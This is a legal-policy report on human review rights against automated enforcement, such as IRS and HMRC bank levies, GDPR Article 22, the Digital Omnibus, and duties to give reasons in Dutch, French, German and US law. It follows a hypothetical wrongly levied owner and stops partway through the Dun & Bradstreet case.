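# Rights to human review of automated decisions as protection for owners

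## What does a right to human review protect an owner against?

A right to human review entitles a person to have another person examine a decision that software made about them, and change it if it is wrong. Such rights exist in tax procedure, public administration rules and data protection law. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) find in the GDPR a clear policy preference for keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a decision takes effect only after a person approves it.

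Owners have a particular interest in these rights because ownership has practical effect only through the decisions of other people and offices. A homeowner can sell her house if the land registry records her as the holder of the title. A depositor can spend her savings if the bank releases them. When a debtor refuses to pay her, a court has to order payment and a bailiff, the officer who seizes goods under a court's authority, has to carry out the order. The same offices can also act against her. HMRC's *Proposals to tackle lower value tax debts* (2026), a consultation by the British tax authority, lists court judgments, orders freezing a bank account, charges on property, the seizure and sale of goods, direct recovery from bank accounts, and insolvency proceedings for unpaid tax. An owner who relies on these offices also needs somebody who can stop them when they act against her by mistake.

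### Detecting, deciding and carrying out

Automated enforcement uses software to detect a breach or debt, decide what follows, or carry out the decision against someone's assets. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has programs that do all of this. The IRS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* describes one of them, the Federal Payment Levy Program. IRS systems create a weekly file of unpaid accounts, and a Treasury system compares the file with the payments that federal agencies are about to make. The IRS then transmits levies, which take money or goods to satisfy a debt, against the accounts that matched.

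The IRS staff manual *5.19.9 Automated Levy Programs* (2026) describes a related program that takes state income tax refunds. Certain status codes on a tax debt put it on the program's list, and codes for bankruptcy, an agreed payment plan, military deferment or the taxpayer's death take it off. The IRS sends the list to 38 states and the District of Columbia, in most cases every two weeks, and they match it against the refunds they owe and send the money to the IRS electronically. The decision to take someone's refund is therefore the result of a filter, and no official needs to have considered that person's case.

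Elsewhere software does only part of the work. *5.11.4 Bank Levies* (2018), the IRS manual's chapter on bank accounts, distinguishes levies that a revenue officer prepares on paper from levies that the officer initiates and the case system prepares and issues. The officer still decides whether to levy in the second case, but the system will not generate the levy if the required notices have not gone out. Britain's existing power over bank accounts, Direct Recovery of Debts, uses a manual process throughout.

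Errors can enter at any of these steps, and they are often mundane. Examples in the IRS manual include a payment that staff did not post in time and a payment plan that they did not load into the system in time. In both cases the levy is correct according to the record, but the record is out of date. In Britain, the Association of Taxation Technicians has heard of debts being pursued while claims were still open because of delays or errors at HMRC, according to London Business News' *'Leave you with nothing to pay the rent'*.

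### A wrongly levied account

Suppose a tax office's data-matching program confuses two people with the same name and similar dates of birth. One owes £3,000 in tax. The program attributes the debt to the other, Marta, who owes nothing and has £9,000 in the bank, and the tax office levies her account. HMRC's consultation lists this mistake, in which the account holder is not liable for the debt, among the errors that an automated process will produce in "very rare circumstances".

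What happens to Marta's money depends on the role people play in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes kinds of human involvement by whether the process can produce a result without the person. With a human in the loop, there is no result until that person acts. With other kinds of involvement, including review on request and human oversight, the process runs by default and someone can interrupt it. Under review on request, Marta has to ask before anyone looks. Under human oversight, supervisors watch the running system and intervene when they see a reason to.

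When a human is in the loop, a match produces only a proposed levy, which a person must approve. Direct Recovery of Debts comes close to this arrangement for individuals. HMRC's *Issue Briefing* on the power guarantees each of them a face-to-face visit before HMRC considers using it, and at the visit agents confirm the person's identity and that the debt is theirs. Companies do not usually get a visit. Marta shows the agent her papers, and the levy stops before any money leaves her account. This takes a lot of labour, however, and HMRC used the power only 19 times in two years before pausing it during the pandemic. The protection also depends on the official checking the case, since one who approved everything would let Marta's levy through. Baum and Laux observe that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight.

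When review happens only on request, the levy goes out before any review. An American bank must then hold the money for 21 calendar days and pay it over on the next business day, unless the IRS has released the levy. During those three weeks, the IRS can still undo the mistake with a message to the bank. After the bank has paid, the owner has to claim the money from the United States. The IRS manual describes a joint account in which a third party deposited every dollar. The bank may hand over the whole balance for the other holder's tax debt, and it owes the third party nothing even if she proves that the money was hers. Marta would be in much the same position. If the program had taken her state tax refund instead, she would not have had the three weeks, because the IRS applies the refund to the debt before sending her notice of her right to a hearing.

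Britain is moving towards review on request for small tax debts. In June 2026, HMRC consulted on an automated process that would require banks to deduct monthly instalments on its instruction. An objection at any point up to the last deduction would pause the process. HMRC could still visit debtors but would no longer guarantee a visit. The 2026 Budget took the plan forward, according to IBTimes UK's *HMRC Can Already Take Money From Bank Accounts Over Unpaid Tax*, with at least 28 days' notice instead of the 14 suggested in the consultation, and a "refund first" approach to deductions that people challenge as mistaken. The process would apply to companies first and to individuals from July 2029. The terms may still change. HMRC's page on the consultation's outcome, *Tackling lower value tax debts*, promises a code of practice before draft legislation in 2027.

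With human oversight only, the program takes Marta's money on its own schedule, and nobody has to approve the levy or answer her. A supervisor could return the money, but only if her case shows up in whatever the supervisors are watching. Baum and Laux note that a supervisor who reads logs after the event can change how the system treats later cases, while the decision already made stands. Audits work the same way. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, reviewed levies on over two million taxpayers in the year to September 2020. It found that the IRS generally followed the rules, and estimated that it had potentially violated the rights of 1,306 people, fewer than one in 1,500. That is reassuring about procedure, but a levy can follow every rule on notices and still fall on the wrong person, and an audit of this kind would not return Marta's 3,000 in time for the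 rent.

### Five conditions for a review right to work

Whether Marta gets her money back, or never loses it, depends on five conditions. A review right that fails any one of them can leave her no better off than if she had no such right.

1. She receives notice while she can still act on it. A false match makes this harder than usual, because the tax office may have sent its earlier letters to the other person's address. HMRC's new power is for people who repeatedly fail to respond, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, in LITRG's *Proposals to Tackle Lower Value Debts* (2026), doubted that an automated process could tell those who refuse to engage from those who are unable to. Marta would be a further case: she did not reply because nobody had written to her.

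2. She receives reasons that let her find the error. HMRC's planned notice could include a breakdown of the debt with interest and penalties. That would help a real debtor check the sum. Marta needs to know which record tied the debt to her. Officials may not have much to tell her, either. A state refund that the IRS has levied can take four to six weeks to appear on the taxpayer's account, and in the meantime staff sometimes have to ask the taxpayer for a copy of the state's letter.

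3. The reviewer is able to overrule the decision, which takes information, competence, time and authority. Authority tends to come in pieces. HMRC's complaints staff can put right poor service, but a complaint cannot by itself overturn a tax debt or the decision to collect it, so Marta has to find the separate route for objections. Under the existing power, HMRC's *Your rights and responsibilities* allows five grounds of objection, and hers would be that no sum was due. In the United States the hearing that the IRS must normally offer before a first levy deals with many issues, such as other ways to pay, but lets people contest the debt itself only in some cases, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Levies* explains.

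4. Either a stay of enforcement (a pause while the review runs) keeps the money where it is, or the authority gives it back promptly. The two countries differ in what happens when the reviewer is slow. HMRC has 30 working days to decide an objection under its existing power, and the money stays in the bank meanwhile. An American bank must pay when its 21 days are up, whether or not an official has finished reading the file, unless the IRS asks for more time, as its manual advises when ownership is in dispute. A backlog therefore costs Marta time in Britain and money in the United States. Time is not free, since she cannot spend what the bank is holding. HMRC's existing power leaves at least £5,000 across a person's accounts, which spares her the worst. The IRS protects no fixed amount once wages reach a bank account, although it must release a levy that leaves someone unable to meet basic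 living expenses.

5. Someone executes the reviewer's order. A bank clerk or a payment system has to lift the hold or return the money, and an official has to correct the record that caused the levy. It is easy to overlook the record. A debt drops out of the IRS's file to the states when its codes no longer meet the criteria. An official who refunds Marta but leaves the debt against her name has repaired one payment, and the next file may take another.

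The stay matters more than its place in the list suggests. Marta can cope with late notice, thin reasons and a slow reviewer while the money is still in the account, but once it has gone, each of them lengthens the time she is out of pocket for somebody else's tax.

### Correcting errors and keeping command

A system could meet all five conditions for Marta and still leave people with little command over enforcement as a whole, meaning little practical ability to start, stop and reverse action against assets. Correcting a single error exercises that ability in one case, after someone complains. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish whether a given decision was acceptable from whether people have set adequate limits on the decisions the system may take.

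Protection for the owner and human command of the program can exist separately. An office that refunded every mistaken levy within a day would serve Marta very well, even if nobody there understood the matching program or could switch it off without halting tax collection. A minister who could stop the program with one order would have command of it, but Marta might still wait a year for her money. The difference grows with the number of cases. HMRC counts about 4.8 million individuals and companies with debts under the limits it is considering, and about 11.5 million such debts. Not all of them would qualify, since many engage with HMRC, but officials will not visit them all. HMRC's stated aim is a routine automated process with trained staff for the exceptions, so officials would see only the cases flagged by an indicator or raised by an objection.

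This is also why the matter comes up in debates on AI risk. Some people argue that an economy in which AI systems do most of the work could stay under human control as long as people own the capital, because the owners would collect the income and decide how to use it. That control would depend on registries, banks, courts and bailiffs acting on owners' claims under human direction. If AI systems came to do most of the detecting, deciding and carrying out in these institutions, owners would depend on those systems to enforce their titles. The right to have a person reverse one wrong levy would not determine who directed the rest of that work.

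## When does Article 22 of the GDPR entitle an owner to a human decision?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions, and paragraph 3 requires safeguards, including human intervention, for two of them. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, and rarely matters for a debt. After an automated levy, an owner's rights under the article depend on who took the money, whose name was on the account and what her country's legislation provides.

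### The decisions that the article covers

The right belongs to a "data subject", the human being whose personal data an organisation handles. It binds the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how that data is handled. Three conditions must all hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects concerning the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

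"Decision" has a wide meaning in Article 22. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble extends it to "measures" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. A decision need not be formal, so a transfer out of an account can qualify even if no letter accompanies it.

Organisations most often dispute the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. A program that selects a debtor and issues a levy without anyone looking at the file clearly meets this condition. Article 22 does not apply if an official visits the debtor, checks the debt and then decides whether to proceed. Cases where officials approve whatever the screen shows fall between these two. The officials' involvement counts only if it is meaningful, a test that Dutch courts have applied in cases involving Uber drivers and that a later section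 examines.

A levy clearly has legal effects because it takes property, and so does an asset freeze because it stops the owner from using her property. Lesser steps are harder to classify. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities ask whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or has a prolonged effect. A card payment that fails for an hour would rarely qualify, but an account that stays blocked over the end of the month, when the rent is due, probably would.

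### When a score is the decision

Enforcement often involves several organisations. One company matches names to debts or scores accounts for fraud, and a bank or a collector acts on the result. Each can then claim that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred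 the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the agency knew how it calculated the score but would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

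The judgment also settled an older dispute over whether the "right not to be subject" to a decision is a right the person has to invoke or a prohibition the controller has to obey even if no one complains. The Court read it as a prohibition in principle. That helps owners, who often learn only after a decision has affected them that software made it.

A wrong match or fraud score can therefore itself be the decision, and the company that produced it can owe the owner the safeguards. The Court did not fix how strongly a recipient must draw on a score, so it is unclear whether the score counts as the decision when a bank turns down half of the low scorers. The case also concerned contracts, so applying it to a tax office that follows a contractor's match would extend it, although the reasoning about the gap fits that situation equally well.

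### Three exceptions and two levels of protection

The prohibition does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

The data protection authorities read the contract exception narrowly. In their view, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. A bank with enough staff to read its loan applications would struggle to meet that test. Explicit consent is also of limited use to organisations, because people must be able to refuse it freely. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, people are unlikely to have that freedom when a public authority is asking.

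For both of these exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In this report's terms, this is review on request, because the decision can take effect before anyone asks for a human.

Paragraph 3 does not mention decisions that a law authorises, but the authorising law must itself lay down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights. Legislatures have chosen different measures. Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by software unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create that reason before the assessment by writing in a designated free-text field on the return. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, before its 2025 reform, gave the person recourse only after the decision. The controller had to notify the person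 in writing, and the person then had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated.

An owner has a strong argument for human review even if the law authorising an automated decision provides no safeguards. Recital 71, which names tax-evasion monitoring among the uses that a law may authorise, says that safeguards should "in any case" include human intervention. In *SCHUFA* the Court drew on that recital when it listed the minimum safeguards an authorising law has to contain: human intervention, the chance to state one's view and the chance to challenge the decision. The owner may have to make this argument in court, though, while a bank's customer can rely on the words of paragraph 3.

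National legislatures can also restrict the Article 22 right itself. Article 23 allows this for purposes that include taxation and the enforcement of civil law claims, which cover most of an owner's dealings with tax offices and bailiffs. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of the right.

### The levy on Marta's account

Suppose Marta, whom a data-matching program confused with a tax debtor, lives in an EU country, and no official looked at her case before the levy. The GDPR governs ordinary tax collection, and all three conditions of paragraph 1 hold. She has no contract with the tax office and has not consented, so the office needs a law that authorises it to levy by software alone. A general power to collect unpaid tax may not be enough. If the law contains no safeguards suited to automated decisions, Marta can argue that the exception does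 not apply and that the levy was unlawful from the start.

If the statute contains safeguards, she can rely on them. Her bank can offer little more, because it deducted the money on the tax office's instruction. A bank employee could confirm that the deduction matched the instruction but could not judge whether she owed the tax. For that, she needs a review by someone at the tax office, the controller that took the decision.

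Marta's position changes if the bank itself blocks the account because its fraud software has flagged her. The bank would probably rely on its contract with her, and paragraph 3 would then apply. She would have a clearer written right to human review from her bank than from the state. If the bank froze the account under a duty in anti-money-laundering law, she would again depend on whatever safeguards that law provides.

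Article 22 does not stay enforcement of a decision while it is under review. Under the GDPR's general rules, a controller has one month to respond to a request and can extend this by two months for complex cases. A tax office could therefore take up to three months to respond and still comply, while the owner went without the money.

Articles 16 and 18 help Marta more than Article 22 does with timing and with the faulty record. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data about her corrected. Article 18 lets her demand that the office restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks their accuracy. This is close to a stay, but the office may still use the data for legal claims or for reasons of important public interest, and a tax office is likely to argue that collecting tax qualifies on both grounds.

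### The levy on a company's account

Suppose Marta also runs a bakery through a limited company of which she is the only shareholder. The same program confuses the company with another of a similar name and takes the money from the business account. Article 22 gives the company no right to a human decision, because the GDPR protects natural persons, meaning human beings. Recital 14 expressly excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details.

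Marta might try to claim in her own right, because she will draw no salary that month and the levy therefore affects her significantly. But the program used the company's tax number and debts, and the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Her claim would be stronger if the company bore her surname, because in a 2010 case on farm subsidies the Court of Justice accepted that a legal person may rely on the fundamental right to data protection where its official title identifies a human being. A baker who trades without a company does not have this problem, since the debts of the business are her own.

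Article 22 excludes companies because data protection grew out of the right to private life, and a company has no private life in the ordinary sense. The exclusion makes much less sense as a limit on protecting property, because people own a large part of the economy indirectly, through shares in companies, pension funds and investment funds. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in a company is not the subject of a decision to seize that company's machines, although she bears part of the loss. A common-law trust is not a legal person, and its trustee holds the assets, so a trust with a human trustee might come within the article while one with a corporate trustee would not.

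British data protection law has the same limit, which matters for the levies that Britain is planning. HMRC's automated deductions are due to start with companies, so the first owners affected will have no data protection right to a human decision. The European Convention on Human Rights does protect the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and tax and court procedure generally give companies ways to object, but none of these protections is a right against automation as such.

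### Criminal investigations

Directive 2016/680, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors or other competent authorities process data to investigate crime or carry out criminal penalties. This matters to owners because these authorities freeze and confiscate assets. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

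The article itself therefore sets the minimum, even though every exception must be authorised by law. If an authority's software froze Marta's account on suspicion of money laundering, she could rely on an express guarantee of human intervention, which Article 22 does not give her for a tax levy. She would have to rely on it through national law, because a directive works through the legislation each country passes to implement it. The directive, too, protects only human beings.

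### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposed text would allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing only where the contract, legal-authority or consent exception applied. Logically, this changes almost nothing, since "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" permit the same decisions. Courts may still treat the two wordings differently, because they tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

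The proposal's larger change was to the contract exception. A decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank would still have to show that it needed to decide on a loan before making the contract, but it would no longer have to show that it needed to automate the decision. The proposal kept the exception for decisions authorised by law, so the rules for a tax levy would not have changed.

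EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission's proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, seemed at first to agree. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, marked changes to the Commission's wording, and EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the weakening of Article 22 was gone. EDRi still wanted the whole package rejected.

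By 21 May an amendment to Article 22 had returned in a different form. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the article again begins with the data subject's right not to be subject to an automated decision, followed by the three exceptions. Human intervention and the chance to state one's view and contest the decision remain guaranteed only under the contract and consent exceptions. However, Recital 38 of that draft keeps the Commission's main point that a human's ability to take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from leaving it to software. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

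Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which criticises the Council's compromise, explains that recitals can influence interpretation but are not binding as articles are. A bank that relied on recital 38 could argue about what "necessary" means, and a customer could answer with the data protection authorities' narrower reading.

The package's changes to the right of access also affect an owner's chances of using Article 22. Marta, for example, would need that right to find out which record tied the debt to her. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The May draft requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples of abuse include requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure or to burden public authorities.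 An owner who wants her file so she can sue the tax office could reasonably ask whether her request would count as abuse.

The Council kept revising its text after May. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the presidency moved a clause on the use of personal data for AI into a recital in May and returned it to the articles on 3 September. A proposed negotiating mandate followed on 2 October. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* identifies the document containing that position as ST 14756/26. The May wording of Article 22 and recital 38 therefore shows where negotiations stood in May and may differ from the mandate's wording.

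Reporting on the mandate has focused on provisions other than Article 22. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with substitutes. Privacy campaigners dispute that the definition is unchanged. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays the views of the Austrian group noyb, reports that user IDs and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. If that is right, it matters for Article 22 too, because a contractor that scored accounts by number alone could claim to handle no personal data and so to owe nobody a human decision.

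*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that the governments of Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but The Paypers lists Germany as a supporter. The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and Netzpolitik expects it to do so in February 2027. According to noyb's account in The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Parliament and the governments will negotiate once Parliament has voted, and Article 22 stays as it is until they agree.

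### Permission with safeguards in Britain

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with new articles. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, without relying on the exceptions for contract, law or consent. The main remaining restrictions concern sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.

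In exchange, the safeguards apply more widely, covering every significant decision of this kind about an individual, including those that rest on statutory authority. The controller must provide information about the decision and enable the person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If HMRC's automated deductions reach individuals in 2029 without meaningful human involvement, a person in Marta's position should be able to rely on these safeguards directly. On this point the more permissive law is clearer than Article 22, although she can still obtain human intervention only after the decision.

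### Arguments for and against loosening

The best argument for loosening Article 22 concerns its contract exception. If "necessary" means that no human could make the decision, the exception covers almost nothing, since bank clerks decided on loans long before software did. Businesses then either keep a clerk in the process as a formality or accept a legal risk, and neither helps customers much. The Commission's stated aim of greater legal certainty addresses a real problem.

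Fast automated decisions can also protect owners. If a bank needed an employee to review a suspicious transfer before stopping it, it would often act too late to keep a customer's savings from a fraudster. Employers have pressed for looser rules across the whole package. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) accuses the Council of backing away from simplification.

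Opponents of a loose reading of the contract exception can reply that the remaining safeguards all depend on the customer acting. A strict reading often requires a bank to involve a human before it closes an account, while a loose one lets it close the account immediately and provide human review only on request. A customer who doesn't know that software made the decision, or can't find out where to object, then loses the protection.

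noyb also complains that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure and carried out no fundamental rights assessment. Netzpolitik reports that Germany wanted an impact assessment beforehand. Without one, it is hard to tell how many decisions would pass from employees to software.

Customers lose more from the change when the bank's decision is harder to undo. Review after the fact is tolerable for a refused loan, because the bank can still lend the money later and the applicant can try elsewhere in the meantime. It is a poor substitute for a person's prior approval when the bank closes an account and the customer's mortgage payments start to fail. A legislature could relax the contract exception for decisions that are easy to undo and still require a person's approval before a bank closes or freezes an account, except for short emergency blocks against fraud. Neither the Commission's proposal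 nor the Council's May draft makes that distinction.

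## What reasons must an owner be given for an automated decision?

A reviewer can correct an error only if she or the owner can find it. Suppose Marta knows only that the tax office has taken €3,000 from her account. She can insist that she owes nothing, but many real debtors say the same, so a reviewer who sees a debt on the screen has little reason to believe her. If she knows that a program matched her to the debt by her name and a similar date of birth, she can send a copy of her passport and probably settle the matter by post.

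A duty to give reasons requires an authority to explain a decision well enough for the person affected to contest it. Courts need the reasons too, because a judge who does not know which facts the authority relied on cannot compare them with the evidence or the statute. An official who has to write down why a person owes a sum must also open the file, and may notice an error such as two different tax numbers. Software can remove this benefit by filling in the reasons from a template without anyone opening the file.

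### Reasons under EU law

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person a right to good administration, which includes the right to be given reasons for decisions. It binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, which seldom take money from people's bank accounts. Against a national tax office, an owner has to rely on a general principle of EU law that requires national authorities to give reasons when they apply EU rules. This principle covers customs duties and VAT but usually not income tax or local property tax, where national law determines what reasons the owner must be given.

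The Court of Justice applied the principle to an owner in its 2019 judgment in *PI*. Austrian police had closed a massage parlour on the spot because they suspected unlicensed prostitution. Austrian legislation did not require them to give the owner a written decision with reasons, but required her to give reasons when she applied to have the closure annulled. The Court held that EU law precluded these rules, which made her argue against grounds the police had never set out.

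These duties also protect companies. Marta's bakery has no right to a human decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but if a program wrongly took its money for VAT, the company could demand reasons, just as Marta could.

### Black boxes in Dutch courts

Dutch courts have set out in some detail what reasons must contain when a decision relies on software calculations. In the leading case, a conservation group challenged the permits of several livestock farms. Such farms may need a permit to operate or expand because they give off ammonia, a nitrogen compound that settles on nature reserves and damages them. A national programme that began in 2015 required authorities to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit and whether the reserve had room for it.

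The Raad van State (Council of State, 2017), the highest general administrative court, found that the group faced a "black box" because it could not check how the authorities had reached their decisions. This put the two sides on an unequal footing in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the decisions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The publication had to let others assess the material, or have an expert assess it, and dispute it with arguments.

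Anyone could use AERIUS online, and the ministers had published 190 factsheets with it, but a person could run the software and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, a commentary on the ruling (Benhadi, 2019), lists gaps that the court found. Projects that deposited less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year needed no permit, but the calculations behind that threshold were missing. The ministers also had not shown how they arrived at the percentage of farms they expected to close, or described how the program allowed for farmers moving animals closer to the reserves.

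Two earlier cases about noise models had led up to this. In 2015 the minister responsible for a ring road in Groningen left the model's coordinates out of the noise report because they took up too much space, and argued that opponents could have made an appointment to see them. The court rejected this argument and required the authority to attach the data, put them online, or at least state in the report where people could inspect them. Benhadi adds that the way a program handles its inputs matters as much as the inputs. In a 2014 case someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow, and the software silently ignored it, so a list of the inputs alone would have suggested an error that had no effect on the result.

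The nitrogen ruling is less favourable to owners than it looks, because the farmers held the permits and the duty to give reasons helped the people who wanted to annul them. The programme had received 4,299 permit applications by the end of 2016, and the Raad van State acknowledged that uncertainty over permits made projects harder to finance. The court still struck the programme down in 2019, on nature conservation grounds. If an authority cannot explain its software, even decisions that favour owners may not survive a challenge.

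In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court, which hears tax cases, adopted the black-box reasoning for property valuations, which affect nearly every homeowner. Municipalities estimate each property's value every year, and owners pay tax on the estimate. In the case before the court, an official could at first justify the price per square metre only by referring to the computer. According to an official cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value*, almost all municipalities use tools from five companies.

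The Supreme Court accepted that an authority need not hand over information that it cannot consult itself. But if an owner wants to check a valuation that a program wholly or partly produced, the authority must let the owner inspect and verify the choices, data and assumptions behind it, even if no document sets them out yet. A municipality that buys valuation software must therefore be able to get an explanation from the supplier.

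An advocate general's opinion to the Supreme Court (Parket bij de Hoge Raad, 2023) suggests that if an authority's only explanation is "computer says no", the court should correct the imbalance between the authority and the owner through the burden of proof or the weight it gives the evidence. This is more useful to an owner than an order to explain the decision better, because the authority may lose the dispute over the value itself.

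The official in the 2023 case relied on a national valuation guide, which was a better answer than citing the computer. The advocate general called this "the experts say no", and it can be just as hard to contest. In 2019, an appeal court in The Hague had noted that municipalities and their contractors wrote such guides with little or no input from owners, and that the public version of the guide at issue left out the market data. The court gave the guide weight only where the party relying on it supplied figures it could check.

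Publishing more information does not always help. A response on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, reported that valuing property involves dozens and perhaps hundreds of algorithms, and asked that the duty to give reasons cover the whole process instead of each algorithm separately. That is sensible up to a point, but a description of the whole process could easily leave out the recorded floor area of a house, which the owner needs to see if it is wrong.

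### France and Germany

French law requires an authority to state in an individual decision that an algorithm produced it. A fully automated decision without this notice is void. The person can then ask which data the authority used, where the data came from, which parameters it applied to their case, and how it weighted them.

In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation against the constitution, upheld fully automated administrative decisions subject to conditions. The authority must be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to the person. If it cannot disclose the algorithm's main characteristics without breaching a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. The Council therefore barred authorities from using, as the sole basis of an individual decision, a system that can revise its own rules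 without the authority's control and validation.

The ban still allows some machine learning. A tax office could train a model, test it, freeze its rules and have officials validate each new version. It would still have to explain the result to the taxpayer, which may be the harder condition to meet for a model with millions of parameters. French law also protects secrets about the detection of offences, so an owner may learn less about software that flagged her for suspected fraud.

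Section 39(1) of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a written decision to contain the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to it. One exception in section 39(2) covers authorities that issue similar decisions in large numbers or with the help of automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons. The Fiscal Code contains the same exception for tax decisions.

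The exception makes sense for a tax assessment that follows the taxpayer's own return, since she knows what she entered. It works badly for mistaken identity, because the office relies on its own record to decide whether a case calls for reasons, and that record lists Marta as an ordinary debtor. Another provision of the Fiscal Code helps a little by requiring an order attaching a bank account to state what the debt is for. Marta would learn that somebody owed income tax for 2023 and could work out that it was not her.

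### Reasons in American law

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main American statute on agency procedure, normally requires an agency that denies a written request in one of its proceedings to briefly state its grounds. A levy does not deny a request, so an owner may have to ask for her money back and be refused before this rule applies.

Tax law also requires an explanation at an earlier stage. Under section 7522 of the Internal Revenue Code, certain IRS notices must describe the basis for the tax due, including those a program generates by matching tax returns against reports from employers and banks. But an inadequate description does not invalidate the notice. The taxpayer therefore has a right to an explanation but gains little leverage if the IRS gives her a poor one, unlike a French taxpayer whose automated decision lacks the required notice.

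American courts enforce the duty to give reasons mainly by reviewing the agency's action. They set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A levy based on a matching name would fail that test if the file also contained two different taxpayer numbers. Someone whose property the IRS took for another person's tax has a more direct option, which is to sue for wrongful levy and have the court decide for itself whose property it was.

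The constitutional guarantee of due process can also require an explanation. In Houston, the school district used scores from a private company's secret algorithm as grounds for dismissing teachers, who had a property interest in their jobs. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that their due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that the company had calculated their scores correctly. The case settled before any court decided how much the district had to disclose.

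### What explanation does the GDPR require?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that classed her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that instead showed very good credit standing.

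An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not given a proper explanation. The ruling was final, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had done enough, although it had given no further information. CK sued again. The court's expert then recommended that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

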